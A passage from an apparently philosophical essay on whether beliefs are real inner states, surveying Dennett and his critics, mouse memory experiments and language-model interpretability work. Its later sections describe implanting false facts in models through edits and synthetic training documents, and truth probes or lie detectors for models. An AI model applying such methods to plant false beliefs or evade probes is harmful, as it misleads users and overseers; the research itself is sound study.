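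The other mechanism, from the philosopher Robert Brandom, is social. Someone who says that Cleveland is north of Columbus is committed to Columbus being south of Cleveland, and other people will hold her to it. Believing something would be a social role, somewhat like being a mother, that communities maintain by expecting people to keep their words and actions consistent. If a woman says that a team will lose and then bets on it to win, her friends can ask her to change her bet or explain herself. A doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with a test withdraws the diagnosis and doesn't ask the patient to change. The proposal would be weakened if holding people to what they say made little difference to what they did later. It also fits what Dennett calls opinions better than it fits the beliefs of dogs and babies, whom nobody holds to their word.

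Posłajko also claims that ordinary people are partly wrong about beliefs because they take them to be inner causes. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, a reply to his critics, he presents this as perhaps the riskiest part of his project, and one that research could refute. One critic, Annemarie Kalis, cites anthropologists' work on cultures in which people don't seem to explain actions by inner causes. Posłajko answers that if those people predict each other well, good predictions are weaker evidence for inner causes. Zawidzki thinks any consistent theory has to correct the everyday concept somewhere. For example, the leading representationalists identify beliefs with computational states, which most people would find just as odd as calling them social roles.

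### Beliefs for other people

Curry argues that philosophers have confused attitudes of belief, which people ascribe to each other in everyday life, with cognitive states of belief, which some scientists posit as working parts of the mind. He thinks that one attitude can go with different cognitive states, and one cognitive state with different attitudes.

As an example of the first, he describes three people in a café who all believe there is hot coffee in a mug. Mo, the barista, has in mind a French roast from Guatemala at 196°F. Delia, the customer, is thinking about work and knows only that it is a dark roast and steaming. Her three-year-old son Roger calls every cup and glass a mug and doesn't know there are different kinds of coffee. They share an everyday belief, but the states behind it have different contents and effects. Only Mo is likely to feel proud of the temperature. A representationalist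 could reply that all three share one simple representation and differ in what they add to it, so the example alone doesn't settle the matter.

For the second direction, Curry relies on his version of Ella, in which one set of dispositions supports two beliefs. This is the weaker half of his argument, because Brown and Jones may be saying much the same thing in different words. The case of Anna's duplicate is more convincing, since she and Anna are in the same brain state but have beliefs about different fridges.

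Curry holds that an attitude of belief is a pattern of dispositions that an observer recognises as taking the world to be a certain way. He compares this to being nutritious, since wood is nutritious for termites but not for people. He denies that attitudes are working parts of the mind, but allows that there may also be cognitive states of belief. Evidence against his view would be a finding that people who share an everyday belief also regularly share an inner state, and that differences in the belief go with differences in the state.

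Curry thinks observers must also decide which dispositions belong to a belief. Delia's tendency to blow on her coffee is part of believing that it is hot, but her tendency to sneeze near daisies isn't. In *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, Curry (2023) argues that dispositionalists can't explain such differences without appealing either to interpreters or to something deeper than dispositions. Dennett could instead say that, whether or not anyone is watching, grouping the blowing with Delia's warning to Roger makes her behaviour easier to describe and predict, while adding the sneezing doesn't.

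Curry and Dennett therefore disagree. Curry says that there would be no believers if nobody ascribed beliefs, whereas Dennett thinks that a pattern exists even if nobody can describe it. On Dennett's view, a fox could have believed that there was a hare behind a bush long before any creature ascribed beliefs. Curry has to say that the fox believed this only in relation to later interpreters, if at all.

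### Arguing about the word "real"

The other disagreements are mostly about the word "real". Dennett, Posłajko, Zawidzki and Curry all accept that many belief ascriptions are true, and none of them thinks this requires a discrete vehicle for each belief. Posłajko calls beliefs unreal because he doubts that they form a natural kind, while Dennett calls them real because they are patterns that help us predict behaviour, and both could be right. In *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, Curry argues that whatever makes socially constructed beliefs exist also makes them real by Posłajko's definition.

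Many of Posłajko's critics call that definition arbitrary. He replies that it is useful, though not the only possible one, and that realism is a matter of degree. Witold Hensel, another contributor to the issue of Studia Semiotyczne, doubts that natural kinds can settle the debate. On a strict account of natural kinds, a realist can give up any particular law about beliefs and still insist that they are a natural kind. On a loose account, even kinds that depend on human conventions qualify, so showing that belief is a natural kind does little to show that it is real. Dennett ends *Real Patterns* by declining to say whether his view is a sort of realism or instrumentalism, because he finds it clearer than either label.

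Posłajko and Zawidzki's disagreement is partly factual, since researchers could test whether ascribing beliefs gives better predictions than relying on habit. Dennett's claim that there may be no fact about what Ella believes is also more than a choice of words, because evidence could show it to be wrong. Scientists would have to find brain states that reliably settled such cases, and be able to say what those states meant without first choosing between Brown's interpretation and Jones's.

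## What brains contain

Neuroscientists have used light to control neurons in mice, making the mice afraid of places where nothing bad had happened to them. For at least some kinds of memory, experiments like this count against the third possibility, that there are only dispositions to behave. It is harder to tell whether each memory has its own vehicle. Nearly all the evidence comes from mice, and a mouse's fear of a place is not a belief that can be stated in a sentence.

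### Switching on a memory

In the best-known of these experiments, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (*Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, 2013) worked mainly on the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, which animals need to remember events. They altered mice so that any neuron in the dentate gyrus that became active also made a protein that lets light switch the neuron on. A drug in the food blocked this process, so the researchers left it out when they wanted to mark active neurons.

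A mouse first explored box A without the drug, which marked the neurons active there. The next day, back on the drug, it received electric shocks in box B while light switched on the neurons marked in A. When the researchers returned it to A, it froze, as frightened mice do, although it had never been shocked there. In a third box, C, it froze no more than usual.

Eight mice went through this procedure, as did six others whose marked neurons did not respond to light. Only the first eight became afraid of A. In a second experiment, eleven mice visited both A and C before the shocks, and again they feared only A. When the researchers marked the neurons active in C instead, the mice froze in C and not in A.

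The mice were not in box A when they were shocked, so something inside them must have carried information about it. That is hard to reconcile with (c). The marked neurons also meet part of the definition of a discrete vehicle, because they could be active without the neurons for other boxes. But they were scattered, and the groups for A and C were statistically independent, meaning that being active in one box made a neuron neither more nor less likely to be active in the other. A few neurons will therefore belong to both groups by chance.

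The overlap was about 1% in the dentate gyrus and 30% in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. The same procedure created no false memory in CA1. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that memories there may depend more on when neurons fire than on which neurons fire. If so, switching on all the marked neurons at once would not reproduce the memory, so the failure doesn't show that CA1 has no separate memories.

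Other experiments suggest that memories can get mixed up when they share neurons. Ramirez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers marked neurons throughout the forebrain and reactivated them for much longer. Those mice were afraid only when features of both boxes were present, as if they had formed one blended memory. *The future of integrative neuroscience* (2023) describes mice that learned to expect a shock after a signal. The neurons involved stayed excitable for hours, and a harmless second signal during that time recruited some of them. The next day, the mice froze at the harmless signal too. The toy network had the same problem when its codes overlapped.

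It is unclear how much of a memory's content the light brings back. *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* (2016) notes that artificial reactivation may not have the same content as natural recall. Ramirez and colleagues found that false and genuine memories both increased activity in the amygdala, which is involved in fear. This shows that the mice were afraid in both cases, but not that they remembered the same things about the box.

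### Neurons for people, and nodes for beliefs

Researchers can sometimes record single neurons in people with epilepsy, because surgeons place electrodes in their brains to find where seizures start. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a neuron that responded to very different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to photographs of other people. Another neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

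Such a neuron looks like part of a symbol for a person, which a language of thought needs. But the same neuron might respond whether the patient thinks that Aniston is tall, doubts it or wonders about it. It is also very unlikely to be the only neuron that responds to her. If electrodes sampled 100 neurons out of 100 million, and only one of the 100 million responded to Aniston, the chance of finding it would be one in a million. By similar reasoning, the neuron probably also responds to things the patient wasn't shown.

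To form a belief, a brain would have to join such symbols together. Tekülve and Schöner (2020), in *A neural dynamic network drives an intentional agent that autonomously learns beliefs*, simulated a robot that does this with model populations of neurons. The robot paints canvases and detects the resulting colours. It can learn from a single experience, for example, that red paint on a blue canvas gives green. It stores this belief by linking an unused node to the nodes for the two colours and the result. When its goal is a green canvas, it uses the belief, and it deactivates the belief if the prediction fails.

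The simulation is a very clear example of possibility (a). It shows that neurons could store beliefs separately and learn each one immediately, as Henry learned where his keys were. But the designers gave the robot separate nodes for beliefs, so the simulation is not evidence that brains have them.

### An expectation in many places

Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, used recordings from 139 mice to look for a mouse's expectation in 242 brain regions. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to move it to the centre. The chance of the pattern appearing on the right stayed at 80% for 20 to 100 trials, then dropped to 20% without warning, and later changed back.

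On some trials the pattern was invisible, so the mouse could rely only on its expectation. An observer who always knew the current odds could be right 80% of the time by choosing the more likely side. The mice, which had to learn the odds from experience, were right 58.7% of the time. A model that estimated the odds as well as possible from past trials, and chose each side with a probability equal to its estimate for that side, was right 61.1% of the time.

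The researchers then tried to predict the model's estimate from a weighted sum of neural activity in one region at a time, just before the pattern appeared. They succeeded in 73 regions, or 30% of those tested, ranging from areas that handle the first stages of vision to areas that control movement. About 12 regions would have passed this test by chance. When they added brain imaging data and corrected for the number of regions tested, 58 still passed.

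Neurons also change their activity slowly for reasons unrelated to the task, which could make them appear to track the odds. To allow for this, Findling and colleagues made up 1,000 other series of trials for each session and tried to decode those too. In one recording of 160 neurons, the decoder accounted for 35% of the variation in the real estimate, against 7% for a typical made-up series.

The mice might also have leaned towards the side where they expected the pattern. The researchers could predict the estimate from videos of the mice's bodies in 65 of 171 sessions. But the neurons also carried information about the part of the estimate that the videos could not predict.

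It is less clear what the neurons represent. An average of the mice's own last five or six choices fitted their behaviour better than an average of where the patterns had been, and the same was true of the neural activity. The state could therefore represent that the pattern will probably be on the right, or that the mouse has mostly been choosing the right. Findling and colleagues accept that others might call the signal preparation for movement in some brain regions and attention in others, but they think the name matters less than the signal's ability to predict choices. The difference does matter for the dispute about belief, because a mere readiness to turn the wheel one way would be closer to (c).

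In a distributed encoding, each element that helps carry one content also helps carry others. Information can be in many places without being encoded this way, just as a town can contain thousands of copies of a newspaper, each with the whole story. Of the 40 regions with information about the pattern's actual position, 25 also had information about the expectation, which is some evidence of a distributed encoding. But different neurons within a region could carry the two kinds of information.

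Some information is more local. In *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024) had mice judge the pitch of sounds while the rewards for the two answers varied. They could decode the sound from the auditory cortex regardless of which reward the mouse expected, and the choice from an area that helps control movement. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) likewise found that some kinds of information were represented much more widely than others. Neither finding suggests that mice store everything they know in the same way.

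### The same behaviour from changing neurons

A memory might also move from some neurons to others. In *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed neurons for a month while mice ran through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. A cue at the start signaled whether to turn left or right. The published data cover five mice and 182 recording sessions. The mice kept performing well, but individual neurons gradually changed what they responded to, a change researchers call representational drift.

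Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the data from four of the mice in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*. They report that 60% of the neurons strongly tuned to a location in the maze changed their preferred location within two weeks, and 80% within 30 days. On any one day, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity gave the mouse's position with an average error of about 47 cm, compared with 1.5 metres for guessing. Weights that worked on one day did worse on others. A single set of weights fitted to several days at once still worked, but not as well as weights fitted to each day separately. Changing the weights by 12–25% per session was enough to do as well as the daily weights, and Rule and colleagues think that real connections between neurons can change that fast.

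Recent work has looked for something more stable in the population as a whole. A small example shows what this could be. Suppose that neuron 1 fires three times a second at the left end of a maze and once a second at the right end, and neuron 2 does the reverse. A month later the two have swapped roles:

| | Left end, neurons 1 and 2 | Right end, neurons 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
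| A month later | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Each neuron now prefers the other end, but the patterns for the two ends differ from each other exactly as much as before.

Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) found something similar on a much larger scale in a preprint, *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*. They tracked more than 110,000 neurons in six mice that walked round a figure-8 maze in 14 sessions over 47 days. The activity for the same place had a correlation of 0.47 between neighbouring sessions and only 0.12 between the first and last. They also measured how similar the activity for each place was to the activity for every other place. These similarities hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between sessions, compared with 0.21 when they shuffled the places.

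The stable structure doesn't explain how the rest of the brain copes with drift. In the small example, a brain area that had learned to treat neuron 1 as a sign of the left end would now be wrong every time and would have to relearn which place each neuron indicates. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, show that relearning is easier if drift consists of abrupt jumps in a few neurons than if all neurons change slightly. They report that real drift does not look like a long series of small random steps.

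Some neural responses drift more than others. *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* (2021) found that a single neuron could keep some of its preferences while its responses to natural scenes changed. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) attributes part of the drift to changes in how animals take in what they see. In the hippocampus, marked neurons can keep their link to a place for a long time. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023) describes mice that explored a box when they were 17 days old. Mice normally forget such experiences from that age. When the mice were 63 days old, researchers switched on the neurons they had marked at 17 days and gave the mice shocks in a different place. The mice became afraid of the box they had explored 46 days earlier.

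Drift shows that a mouse's knowledge of a maze need not be tied to a fixed set of neurons. This fits Dennett's view, because "it knows which way to turn" stays true and useful for a month, while a list of the neurons involved goes out of date. But a representationalist can say that the vehicle of that knowledge is a pattern across the whole population of neurons, which changes slowly enough for other brain areas to keep up. Researchers could also use a simple calculation to read the mouse's position from its neural activity on each day, so drift does not support (c).

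### "Belief" as a probability

Neuroscientists often use "belief" for a probability distribution, which is a set of possibilities with a probability for each. A mouse that gives an 80% probability to a pattern being on the right and 20% to it being on the left has one belief in this sense, not two. Suppose the mouse then sees a faint flicker that has a 30% chance of occurring if the pattern is on the right and a 60% chance if it is on the left. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the flicker for that side, which gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the right and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the left. The right is now twice as likely as the left, so its new probability is about 67%.

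According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and revises its model of the world to reduce the errors. Gładziejewski explains that a brain that can't apply Bayes' rule directly could come close to it by minimising a quantity called variational free energy:

F = Σ Q(M) log₂[Q(M)/P(M)] − Σ Q(M) log₂ P(D|M).

Here P(M) is the starting probability of each possibility M, Q(M) is the brain's new probability for it, and P(D|M) is the probability of the sensory data D if M is true. The first sum is the cost of moving away from the starting probabilities, and the second part is the cost of explaining the data badly. For the mouse and the flicker, the costs in bits are:

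| New probability for the right | Cost of the change | Cost of poor fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 67% | 0.07 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 1.24 | 1.56 |

The total is lowest at the answer that Bayes' rule gives.

The two quantities resemble the two parts of a description length. Gładziejewski therefore argues that brains themselves learn by extracting real patterns from sensory data. The most efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an event with probability p. A mouse that knows the pattern is on the right 80% of the time could record the pattern's position in an average of 0.72 bits per trial instead of 1. Gładziejewski admits that nobody knows whether brains use codes this efficient.

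Gładziejewski's thesis concerns how people come to see a world of doors, tigers and other people, some of whom they take to have beliefs. It can explain how Anna's flatmate picks out a pattern in Anna's behaviour, but not what in Anna produces it. Gładziejewski also accepts that a brain in a vat would extract the same patterns if a computer sent it the same signals. His patterns, like Dennett's, can therefore be real whatever causes them.

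Probability distributions in the brain, if they exist, are like beliefs in that they represent something about the world and guide action, but they differ from beliefs in other ways. A brain may have a distribution for the angle of an edge, about which the person has no opinion. The probabilities in a distribution must also add up to 100%, so the brain can't change one without changing others. And there is no clear probability at which belief begins. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a thousand assigns a 99.9% probability to losing, yet many people would hesitate to say that she believes she will lose.

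Active inference, a version of predictive processing that covers action, can represent an animal's goal mathematically as something the animal expects to happen. Some philosophers thought this left no room for desires. Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer replied in 2022 that the theory's models of decision-making do contain desires, under another name. If they are right, the theory and folk psychology can both be true, but a "belief" in the equations may be a desire in everyday terms.

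Researchers disagree about how literally to take all this. Gładziejewski thinks brains contain such models, while others treat the mathematics only as a useful way to describe what brains do. If it is only a description, saying that a brain circuit has beliefs is much like taking the intentional stance towards it, and is no evidence of inner vehicles. Findling and colleagues provide some support for Gładziejewski's view. In 92 of the 242 regions, they could decode the logarithm of the odds that the mouse should expect. With such a code, a brain can apply Bayes' rule by addition. For example, odds of 4 to 1 for the right have a base-2 logarithm of 2. The flicker subtracts 1, leaving a logarithm of 1, which corresponds to odds of 2 to 1. But the task had only two possible outcomes, which makes it hard to rule out other codes.

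The probabilistic use of "belief" therefore supports the general idea that inner states with content guide action, but not the idea that each belief is a separate state. It could replace the everyday use only if it predicted as much about people as folk psychology does, and nobody has written down the distribution that would predict Anna's shopping.

### What would have to be measured

A mouse's expectation in this task reflects a few recent trials, and its fear of a box mainly affects where it freezes and which places it avoids. By contrast, Anna can learn about the milk from a carton or a text, combine that information with almost anything else she knows, and still believe it after a night's sleep. Finding a belief like hers in the brain would require experiments on people.

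Researchers could teach people simple facts, such as that the milk is finished, by showing some people and telling others, and then train a decoder on brain recordings from the first group. If the decoder also worked on the second group, it would be detecting what people had learned rather than what they had seen. To detect belief, it would also have to distinguish people who believed the milk was finished from people who only imagined or feared it, and find the belief even when people weren't thinking about milk. Recordings of activity alone might miss a belief stored in the connections between neurons.

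The researchers would then have to change the state and observe the effects. If Anna stopped believing that there was milk, adjusted her plans for tea and shopping, and kept all her unrelated beliefs, the state would be a discrete vehicle, even if its neurons also served other beliefs. If they could read the belief but never change it without disturbing unrelated ones, the result would favour a distributed encoding without discrete vehicles. Possibility (c) would become more plausible if decoders kept failing to find the belief in people who clearly acted on it, although a simple decoder that nobody had tried might still find it.

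## What language models contain

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word of a text. Researchers can record the activity of every unit in it, change any weight, and run the same sentence again under identical conditions. They can therefore try to read a possible belief from the model, change it, and see which others change too. Nobody can yet do this with Anna's brain and her belief about the milk. Language models also store far more than Networks A and B, which learned fewer than twenty sentences each, but whether they believe any of it is a separate question.

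Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. This vector is called the residual stream. It passes through dozens of layers, and each layer adds two things to it:

new vector = old vector + a + m

Here a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a score for every token that could come next. In Churchland's terms, the residual stream is the model's kinematic state, and the words the model produces are a one-dimensional projection of that state. The weights stay the same from one text to the next.

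Researchers have looked in language models for something like each part of propositional modularity: separate storage, meaning and causal influence.

### Finding and changing a single fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model stores a fact. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by today's standards. When it receives "The Space Needle is in downtown", it continues with "Seattle". To find out which activity carries this information, they ran the model three times, a method they call causal tracing:

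1. They ran it normally and recorded all its activity.
2. They added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model give a wrong answer.
3. They repeated the noisy run, but restored the recorded activity at one token in one layer.

If the third run produces "Seattle" again, the restored activity must have carried information about where the Space Needle is. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject's name, about a third of the way through the layers, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward networks. Meng and colleagues concluded that these networks retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the facts to the position where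 the model produces its answer.

They tested this by rewriting facts. They treated one weight matrix W in a feed-forward network as a lookup table, which receives a key vector k for a subject and returns a value vector v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first recorded its key, k\*. They then searched for a value, v\*, that would make the model answer "Paris" without changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". Finally, they changed the matrix:

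W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The first bracket is the difference between the wanted value and the value the matrix already returned. C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text. If the keys are at right angles and equally common, the formula makes the same change the toy network made when it learned R. The wanted output was 1, the current output was 0, and multiplying R's code by itself gives 4, so the formula adds a quarter of R's code to the weights.

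C matters when keys overlap. Suppose there are two units, and ordinary text uses the first much more, so C has 100 for the first and 1 for the second. The edit should raise the output for a new key, (1, 1), by 1. Without C, it would also raise the output for the common key (1, 0) by 0.5, but with C that rise is only about 0.01, because nearly all of the change goes into the weight that ordinary text rarely uses. Overlap was the main obstacle to storing beliefs separately in shared weights, and this method partly avoids it.

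Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false statements. They checked whether the model preferred the new answer to the old one, whether it still did so when they reworded the question, and whether it kept the right answer for similar subjects:

| GPT-2 XL | Prefers the new answer | Also when reworded | Right about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| After a rank-one edit | 100% | 96% | 75% |
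| After ordinary retraining of one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |

After researchers changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine in a language model, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it did not describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a doctor. This looks a lot like the case of Henry, who forgot only where his keys were.

But each edit works in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a second edit. A person who believed one would normally believe the other. The edit therefore seems to change a link from a name to an answer, which is less than a belief. Needing more edits is less of a problem, since *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes a successor method that can change up to 10,000 facts.

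### Where edits work

If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. At the layer Meng and colleagues usually edited, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there. In most other layers, tracing results had almost no relationship to editing success. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

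Tracing gave Hase and colleagues very little help in choosing where to edit, even when they tried erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them, so location doesn't seem to matter more for erasing. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to do so.

The residual stream makes this plausible. If five layers each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit makes a sixth layer add 10 to the score for "Paris", the model will answer "Paris" even though everything it had stored about Seattle is still there. So a successful edit doesn't show that the edited weights held the old fact, or that the old fact is gone. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. The result is therefore less damaging to their account of how models look facts up than to their use of editing to confirm where the facts are.

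### What else an edit changes

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested what happens to related facts when one fact in a model is edited. For example, if the footballer Lionel Messi moves to a team in another country, he probably lives in a different country. If the singer Prince turns out to have another brother, that man is also a sibling of Prince's sister, but Prince's mother stays the same. The researchers used only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit, and only edits that had worked.

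The edited models got between 38% and 66% of these questions right on average. Models did better when Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the question with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. With this prompt, GPT-3, a much larger model, got 78% to 90% right.

The most revealing failures involve facts that the edit should not have changed. After a rank-one edit, GPT-2 kept only 38% of its correct answers to questions about unrelated properties of the same subject. Meng and colleagues had mostly checked other subjects, so their test could not detect this. One likely cause is that the lookup key represents the subject, not the question, so an edit about Prince's siblings can also affect what the model retrieves about his mother.

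The edited models therefore didn't behave like a list of sentences or like a map, because they lost facts that should have stayed and often failed to update facts that should have changed. This suggests that facts about one subject share storage and are hard to separate. But it could also mean that the editing methods were too crude and that better ones would work.

Later researchers have not fully solved the problem. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes such side effects mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations, as one would expect if codes overlap. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) addresses the same problem. In 2025, a newer editing method designed to protect other facts also did badly in tests of whether models use an edited fact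 when it is relevant.

### Reading out truth

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's activity. To build a truth probe, they record the activity for many true and false statements and look for a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest method subtracts the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones. If the average is (1, 2) for false statements and (3, 1) for true ones, the direction is (2, −1). The probe then classifies a new statement by how far its activity lies along that direction.

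*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found evidence that large enough models linearly represent whether a statement is true. It also reports causal evidence that the direction representing truth affects what the models do.

A probe can easily learn to detect something other than truth, though. Suppose it learns from statements like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy". It may only detect whether a city and a country belong together, and will then misclassify "Paris is not in Italy". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that two early kinds of probe failed in basic ways, including on negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also examined whether truth directions still work when statements are changed in such ways.

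The problem persists. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) mentions "role-play failures and spurious correlations" in its subtitle and cites a February 2026 work whose title states that linear representations can change dramatically over a conversation. If they do, a fixed probe could fail even though a new one could still read the information, as happens with representational drift in mice.

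Even a perfect truth probe would not find a separate inner state for each belief. It would use the same direction in the model's activity for statements about Paris, snails and milk. That direction could at most mark a statement as true, and something else in the activity would have to represent what the statement was about. The probe would also work only while the model was processing the statement, but a belief lasts longer than that.

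### The geometry of uncertainty

Researchers can test a readout more strictly if they know in advance exactly what a model should represent. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from simple random processes. They use "belief state" to mean a probability distribution, which is what neuroscientists often mean by "belief".

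One process they describe repeats a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point can work out how likely each stage is to come next:

| Digits seen so far | The fixed 0 | The fixed 1 | The random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

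The last two rows give the same prediction for the next digit but not for the one after it. That later digit is certain to be 0 after 0, 1, but has only a 25% chance of being 0 after 1, 0. A good predictor therefore has to distinguish the two cases before the difference affects its predictions.

Each row of probabilities can be plotted as a point, and for some processes the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues calculated the fractal for a process with three hidden states, then looked for it in a transformer whose residual stream had 64 dimensions. A weighted sum of the activity there reproduced the fractal closely. When they shuffled which point belonged to which sequence, the pattern disappeared, so the method alone could not have produced it.

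A second process had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues could not find these states in the last layer, but did find them in the combined activity of all the layers. In that combined activity, distances between the points representing the states matched distances between the belief states themselves (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched differences in the next-token prediction (R² = 0.31).

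This is a clear case of (b). A simple calculation recovers the content, although in the second network it was spread over several layers. The possibilities also don't each have a separable state, because their probabilities depend on one another. But these were small networks with artificial data, and finding information by regression does not show that the network uses it.

### Training a false fact into a model

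A belief should affect what a system does in many situations. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by giving models false facts, such as the claim that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They cite Dennett and Churchland among the philosophers who influenced their tests.

Slocum and colleagues compared three methods. The first put the false fact in the instructions that the model reads before a conversation. The second was AlphaEdit, a newer method related to rank-one editing. In the third, another model wrote tens of thousands of documents that took the false fact for granted, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained the model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the false fact in answers about other things.

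They first checked how widely the models used the fact by asking for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Models that had read the instructions or trained on the documents usually answered as if cakes baked at 450°F, but the edited models mostly did not.

Slocum and colleagues next told the models that someone had trained them on something false and that they should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the false fact over four turns. The models given the false fact in their instructions often gave it up, while those trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Having the models reason longer before answering made little difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine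 the two methods by training models to accept whatever facts appear inside a special tag. This worked better than plain instructions, but the models still gave up the facts after repeated objections.

The documents worked less well for claims that conflict with basic science. One model learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. Geraldine is similarly split about whether her son smokes marijuana.

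Finally, Slocum and colleagues examined the models' internal activations. Ordinary truth probes mostly classified the false facts as true, whether the model had received them through instructions or documents. The researchers then trained stricter probes to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones from the documents, such as invented recent news. Detecting a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have picked up traces of that wording.

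These results are evidence against the view that nothing inside the model carries the content. The same training changed the model's answers about recipes, safety rules and budgets, and simple probes could often detect its effects in the model's activity. The results provide little evidence about whether each fact has its own inner state, because the training could change many weights together and nobody tried to remove the cake temperature afterwards while leaving everything else intact.

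### Swapping a spider for an ant

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) changed a model's internal representations while it answered. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they studied. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they calculated how small changes to the residual stream affect the chance that the model will produce that token, now or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gives a direction for each token in each layer, and they call combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

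Gurnee and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and the direction for "spider" was strongly active in its middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the values for the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the model answered "6".

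In fifty questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model first identified the animal and then worked out how many legs it has, and that the swaps didn't work only because the "spider" direction already contained a little of "8".

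One swap can also change many answers. After Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, it gave China's capital, language and continent when asked about France's. The same method worked less reliably across other topics, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

This is some of the best evidence for reusable symbols of the kind that a language of thought needs. One concept can be swapped for another while the rest of the activity stays the same, and several processes then use the new one. But the symbols are not perfectly discrete. Each is a pattern across many units, and there are more directions than dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. They also represent concepts rather than whole beliefs. Swapping the spider for the ant did not change what the model had stored about spiders' legs, and it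 would presumably have output "8" again once the researchers stopped intervening.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the same information can affect behaviour by different routes. They showed a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So no single inner state controlled everything the model did with the information that the passage was in Spanish.

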